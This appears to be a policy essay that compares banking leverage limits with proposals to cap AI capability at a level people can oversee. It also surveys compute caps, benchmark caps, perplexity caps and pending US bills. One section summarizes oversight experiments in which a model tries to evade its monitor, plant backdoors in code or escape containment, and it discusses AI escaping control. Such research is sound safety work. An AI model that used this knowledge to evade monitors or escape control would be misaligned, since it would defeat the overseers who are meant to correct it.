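Instead of explaining a model, a bank can limit the losses it could cause. If a vendor will not reveal how its credit-scoring model works, the bank could test the model on past loans with known outcomes, use it only for loans of up to C$20,000 and stop after the first 1,000 loans. Even if every borrower defaulted, the bank would lose no more than C$20 million. A similar argument supports limiting holdings of a security that nobody can value.

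In the letter published with *Guideline E-23*, OSFI rejected firms' requests for an exception for third-party black-box models and a grace period for checking vendors' updates. Firms can still use a model for limited purposes before they finish checking it, under their own exceptions policy. They also decide how to govern such models, based on how much risk they are willing to take.

Firms rate the risk of their own models and can check low-risk models less often, which gives them a reason to understate the risk. Basel II had a similar flaw, since it let banks calculate their own risk weights. The incentive is weaker here, because a low rating saves a firm some work but does not directly reduce the capital it must hold.

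OSFI may become stricter about banks' use of AI. In October 2026 its superintendent, Peter Routledge, said that it had moved from a largely hands-off approach to considering minimum standards, which he called a "safety code". Chouiekh (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*, reports that OSFI had no draft yet and needed more AI specialists. The agency's main worries were cyber-attacks and AI agents that act with little human oversight.

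On 30 April, APRA (2026) wrote to the firms it supervises after examining AI at a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds. It applies its existing standards to AI and has no separate one. It expects boards to understand AI well enough to challenge managers, people to be involved in high-risk decisions, and firms to have a fallback when AI supports critical operations. It treats explainability as one of several things to consider when monitoring a model.

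APRA found that many firms fell short. Boards relied too much on vendors' presentations, much as banks relied on credit ratings before 2008. Many internal auditors lacked the skills to assess AI, and some firms depended on one supplier for many of its uses. APRA also warned that firms that failed to adopt AI could fall behind, so it was not asking them to wait until they fully understood the technology.

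The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, took a similar approach in a framework it issued for examiners in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may classify AI uses by their possible consequences and the degree of human oversight, regardless of how technically sophisticated the system is. "Super intelligence" is the framework's term for AI in general.

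OSFI and APRA still expect firms to do most of the work of understanding their products. Dickson took the same view in 2008, when she told MPs that it was up to institutions to say whether they understood their products. CIBC's experience suggests that this approach can go badly wrong.

### When limits held

Canada and Australia did have partial limits, such as the leverage cap, Canada's rules on subsidiaries and its test of whether borrowers could afford higher interest rates. Too few cases exist to show which conditions were essential, but the limits seem to have worked best under these:

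- **Ordinary business paid well.** Australian banks could grow by 15 per cent a year through home lending, so they gave up little by avoiding CDOs.
- **Supervisors could check the rule without valuing the product.** OSFI needed only a bank's assets and capital to enforce the leverage cap.
- **The rule covered the whole banking group and its promises to others.** The Canadian cap left out undrawn credit lines, and the commercial paper freeze reached the banks through vehicles that relied on them.
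- **A breach had a prompt cost.** A bank that exceeded its higher leverage limit lost it for at least four quarters, so banks kept well below the line.
- **Someone in charge was willing to refuse business.** Clark gave up structured products while they were still popular. Spain's inspectors warned about the credit boom, but their governor let it continue.
- **Other rules dealt with simple risks.** Canadian mortgage insurance and five-year deposits protected banks from defaults and rising interest rates, which a limit on complexity would have left untouched.

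## Capping AI capability at what people can oversee

A capability cap would apply a complexity limit to AI by holding systems at a level where people can still judge and correct what the systems do. Company executives, campaigners and members of the US Congress proposed several versions in 2025 and 2026. The proposals differ most over what to measure. Canada's leverage cap suggests that this choice matters a good deal, because the cap left out the credit lines through which the 2007 freeze reached the banks.

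### The highest level people can oversee

The overseeable level is the highest level of AI capability at which overseers can still tell good conduct from bad with a required success rate. Applying this definition means choosing a measure of capability, the overseers and their tools, and the success rate.

In an invented example, an agency asks a team of overseers to examine actions by five AI models. Half of the actions are harmful and half are harmless. The team must catch at least 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flag no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

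| Capability (invented scale) | Harmful actions caught, % | Harmless actions wrongly flagged, % | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 110 | 99 | 2 | Yes |
| 120 | 97 | 3 | Yes |
| 130 | 88 | 8 | No |
| 140 | 61 | 20 | No |

The overseeable level here is 120. If the model at that level takes a million actions a month and one in 10,000 is harmful, the overseers would miss 3 of the 100 harmful actions and wrongly flag about 30,000 harmless ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage one missed action can do, since three mistaken refunds are a nuisance but three stolen weapon designs could be a disaster.

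Small tests can also mislead the agency. If the team saw only 100 harmful actions and caught 97, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 91 per cent. To show with reasonable confidence that overseers miss fewer than one harmful action in 1,000, the agency would need about 3,000 tests without any misses.

A developer knows a model's capability for certain only after training it, so the agency would have to set the cap somewhat below 120. Canadian banks kept a similar margin below their leverage limits. The agency could raise the cap later, because better tools or training for overseers would let them handle more capable models.

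### Limiting training compute

The easiest cap to specify is a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. An inspector can count operations without understanding the model, much as OSFI could enforce its leverage cap without valuing a bank's assets. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 116 days if each chip did 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a site of that size is hard to hide.

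Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes such a cap, suggesting limits of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for running one. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

But developers keep getting more ability out of the same compute. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. All of those models were well under Aguirre's training limit.

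In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute, because developers might soon train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the most capable ones may have used more. That correction is fair, but compute caps still have a serious problem.

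Suppose methods become three times as efficient every year. A model that needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would need about 10<sup>26</sup> in two years. To hold capability steady, a government would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. It would also need to know how fast methods were improving, and companies have commercial reasons to keep that secret.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting how a company divides its compute instead of the size of any one training run. In their illustration, research on making models more capable takes 66 per cent of a company's compute before the limit and 20 per cent after it. Each company would log every job it runs, and Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. The limit would slow progress without setting a maximum level of capability.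 Someone would also have to decide what counts as capability research, and a method that makes models safer may make them more capable too.

### Limiting test scores

A cap on test scores would apply to what a model can do, however little compute went into it. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, and that the growth sped up in April 2024.

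A test can set an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model fails some of it, so a nearly perfect score sets only a lower bound. A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, points out that companies justify releasing their models partly by upper bounds on what the models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had earlier warned that capability evaluations were not on track for the role that governments and companies expected them to play.

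Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, has suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which does not depend on a list of questions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts, so a better model scores lower. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about one half. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's results since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use the measure to inform shared safety standards.

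Pachocki's proposal comes close to capping AI capability at what people can oversee. Developers would agree on a limit and commit not to cross it until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reached a concrete milestone, according to a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

AI developers could reach a fixed capability limit quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit 0.1 below the current best would have taken four and a half years to reach at the old pace, but would take less than eight months at the new one.

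Comparing different companies' models against a common limit is awkward. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do. Smaller pieces are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit than they really were.

Loss also misses what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when developers reward them for solving problems. Kaplan compared loss with an index of test scores:

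| Model | Pretraining loss | Index of test scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Critics of leverage limits similarly worried that banks would move into riskier loans, and Haldane and Madouros responded by adding a second limit.

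Developers could also manipulate the number. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would score badly on ordinary text but lose little real ability. They still think a limit on loss would be worth having alongside other measures.

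### Measuring whether oversight works

Compute and test scores only indirectly measure what matters, which is whether overseers can still catch bad conduct. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They used games in which one AI model, the "Houdini", tries to get past oversight and another, the "Guard", tries to stop it. The cases that matter are those where the Guard is the weaker model.

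The games were simplified versions of real problems:

- In Mafia, five villagers have to work out which player is secretly trying to eliminate them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and the Guard judges which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while the Guard tries to contain it, and a third model narrates what happens.

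Engels and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten games out of eleven. They rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini, then compared both ratings with its general ability. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected more general ability to make no difference until a model was good enough to play, then to raise its Guard and Houdini ratings steadily, and to stop helping once it played perfectly.

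The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | Oversight succeeds, % | Who gains more from extra general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5 | Guards |
| Debate | 51.7 | Guards |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0 | Houdinis |
| Wargames | 9.4 | Guards |

Debate's success rate overstates how well it works, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In all four games, the success rate generally fell further as the gap widened.

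These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and extra ability helps both sides equally. If the Guard directly oversees a model 400 points more capable than itself, its advantage falls to 200 points and it has a 76 per cent chance of success. If it instead oversees a model 200 points above it, and that model then oversees the target, each stage has a 400-point advantage and a 91 per cent chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 83 per cent. Adding a third stage would lower the total to 82 per cent.

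The chain helps only because the game favours the Guard. Without the Guard's 600-point advantage, direct oversight would succeed 9 per cent of the time and the two-stage chain 6 per cent.

The agency could use the same arithmetic to set a cap. A Guard needs an advantage of about 511 points to win 95 per cent of the time. If it starts with a 600-point advantage, it can give up only 89 points, so the agency would have to keep the stronger model within about 90 points of its overseer. Even 95 per cent may be too low if failures are permanent. If each new generation of models carried a 5 per cent chance that people would lose control, the chance of keeping control throughout would fall to one half after 13 or 14 generations.

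No agency should copy these numbers into a rule. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. The Guards were AI models, so the results do not measure what people can oversee. The Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and a model that role-plays an escape might not be able to carry one out. The method is more useful than the numbers because it ties a cap to a testable success rate.

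### Who wants a cap

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that could outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. The first condition resembles a cap at what people can oversee, but the statement includes no test for whether scientists broadly agree.

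Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* argues that a cap might be worthwhile because the danger comes from systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous all at once. A system with only one or two of those qualities can remain a tool that people control, so a cap on the combination would still allow, say, a very capable but narrow system that designs medicines. The argument also relies on reversibility, since a government can lift a cap that turns out to be too low, but people might never regain control of a system that had escaped it.

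Two proposals in Congress would turn some of this into law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

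Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. By early December it had not become law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, which Democrats will control. The magazine *Reason* reported that in November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new session.

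*Reason* also argued that the original bill would criminalise today's AI. The definition invites that objection because it compares AI with human performance, and people could still check the work of a system that matches them at many tasks. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also covers "precursor" traits such as the ability to deceive humans. That ability is closer to what makes a system hard to oversee.

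Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, but had not formally introduced the bill by 4 December. Maloy is a Republican, so the proposal has some bipartisan support. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight.

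A limit on growth gives overseers time to catch up without requiring anyone to decide in advance, as a fixed cap would, what level of capability they can oversee. But most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after it became law. At OpenAI's recent pace, log-perplexity would fall by about 0.23 in that time, roughly three times as much as it fell between 2022 and early 2026.

Two other bills would regulate frontier AI without setting a cap. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Neither had become law by 4 December.

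### The objections

Many researchers expect AI to help people oversee stronger AI. If it does, people will be able to oversee increasingly capable AI, and a fixed cap will soon be too low. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a system in which several weaker overseers penalise risky actions by a stronger agent, and the system adjusts the penalty according to how often things go wrong. With a target rate of 10 per cent bad actions, the actual rate was 9.7 per cent on software tasks and 10.9 per cent in text-based games that test ethical conduct.

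That is encouraging, since the agent was adversarial and more capable than its overseers. But the guarantee assumes that the system learns after each step how harmful the action was. It also controls an average over time, and the researchers acknowledge that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. An agency worried about stolen weapon designs could not accept a 10 per cent rate, and it would learn of a theft too late. The objection is strongest against fixed limits like Aguirre's. A cap that depended on measured oversight, as Pachocki's roughly does, would rise as overseers improved.

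A cap would also deprive people of the benefits of more capable systems. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs, but some of those breakthroughs might need systems above the cap. Suppose a treatment that saves 200,000 lives a year would arrive five years sooner with a stronger AI. If the cap prevented that, a million more people would die. But if the cap also lowered the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average.

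Both sets of numbers are invented, and the comparison depends almost entirely on the risk estimate. Engels and colleagues record how widely experts disagree about that risk. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. Somebody who agrees with LeCun will see a cap as nearly all downside. Canadian home buyers gave up little by taking a five-year mortgage instead of a thirty-year one, so restraint was much easier to accept in banking.

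The hardest objection to answer is probably that rivals might not comply. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

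How much a cap would give up depends on how far ahead the capped companies are. Roll Call also quotes Trump as saying the United States was leading China "by a lot". If Chinese developers were a year behind and kept up their pace, a cap that froze American models at today's level would hold back the best AI for only a year, and after that Chinese models would lead. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run them.

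Chinese developers might slow down if they could no longer learn from stronger American models. Supporters of a cap mostly accept that it has to be international. The Sanders–Casar bill would make a worldwide ban the goal of American foreign policy, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

### Profits and entry

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff and compared them to resident bank examiners, the kind of inspector that Spain stationed in its largest banks. That comparison is about access, and using the record of Canadian and Australian banks to judge a cap on AI capability goes further. What follows is an inference from those two cases. Banks stayed within their limits under several conditions, some of which hold for AI.

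Canadian and Australian banks earned good profits from ordinary business, so they gave up little by avoiding complicated products. This condition holds only in part for AI companies. They can earn money from models that already exist, and in Dean and Larsen's illustration of a company under their limit, serving customers takes 51 per cent of its compute. But a company can charge a high price for a model only while customers cannot get one as good elsewhere. If a cap applied to every company, they would end up selling similar products and competing on price, much as British banks did with ordinary loans before 2008. They would also save a great deal on research, so they might still make money.

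Barriers to entry protected bank profits in Canada and gave the banks' owners more to lose. AI developers have much weaker protection from competitors. A government can refuse to approve a model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Reaching a given ability also takes less compute over time, so more organisations can enter.

Some AI companies are very valuable, so their owners have a lot to lose. But part of that value depends on the hope of building more capable systems, which a cap would forbid, whereas a Canadian bank's licence was valuable because of the business the bank already did.

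### What outsiders can see and understand

A bank's assets and capital appear in its accounts, but outsiders can see much less of AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies, and proposes that they report how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the companies use their compute. In September 2026 a group of organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the companies' models could do.

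Outside assessors have better access than before, but it is still incomplete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. APRA also kept its ratings secret, but as a public authority it could act on what it knew, whereas METR can only report. Hashim and colleagues note that a White House body has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, so outsiders may soon be able to see somewhat more of what AI companies do. Governments could create this visibility more easily than the other conditions.

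The gap in expertise between banks and supervisors was small for home loans, which made up most of the banks' business. That gap mattered less at CIBC, where neither the bank nor OSFI saw the danger in structured credit.

Advanced AI resembles CIBC's position more than the home loans. Pachocki expects models to gain transformative new abilities as log-perplexity falls to about 0.7, but wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". METR reported that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain how to interpret the evidence on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Training more officials, as some people propose for banking, would narrow the gap in understanding between government and companies, but the companies would still not fully understand their own models. This condition fails for the most capable systems but may well hold for weaker ones, which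 is the reason for a cap.

### Innovation abroad and public support

Other countries invented most of the complicated products that hurt banks in 2008, so Canada and Australia could let American and British banks try them first, and many of their own banks had bought little by the time the market collapsed. Their restraint also worked without anyone else's cooperation. OSFI's leverage cap made a Canadian bank safer whatever a British bank did.

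The United States is in a different position with AI because its own companies lead the field. An American cap would hold back the companies that others follow, and the United States has no more advanced country whose mistakes it could learn from. Canada and Australia could again wait and see, for example by limiting how their banks use American AI, which could protect them from some ordinary failures. But a system that escaped human control in another country would endanger them however careful they had been, and a stranger could use a downloaded model to attack a Canadian bank that had never bought one. The condition therefore holds for small countries that want to avoid misusing AI, but not for the largest dangers.

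Public loans and guarantees gave the banks a second chance. That worked because a shortage of cash is temporary and a central bank can create more cash.

Governments could provide similar support after smaller AI accidents by compensating victims or paying to repair damaged computer systems. The SAFE AI Act draft would let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the bill became law, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. But Sanders is worried about disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, which a government can't undo by paying for the damage. If people lost control of an AI system altogether, there might be no public authority left that could help.
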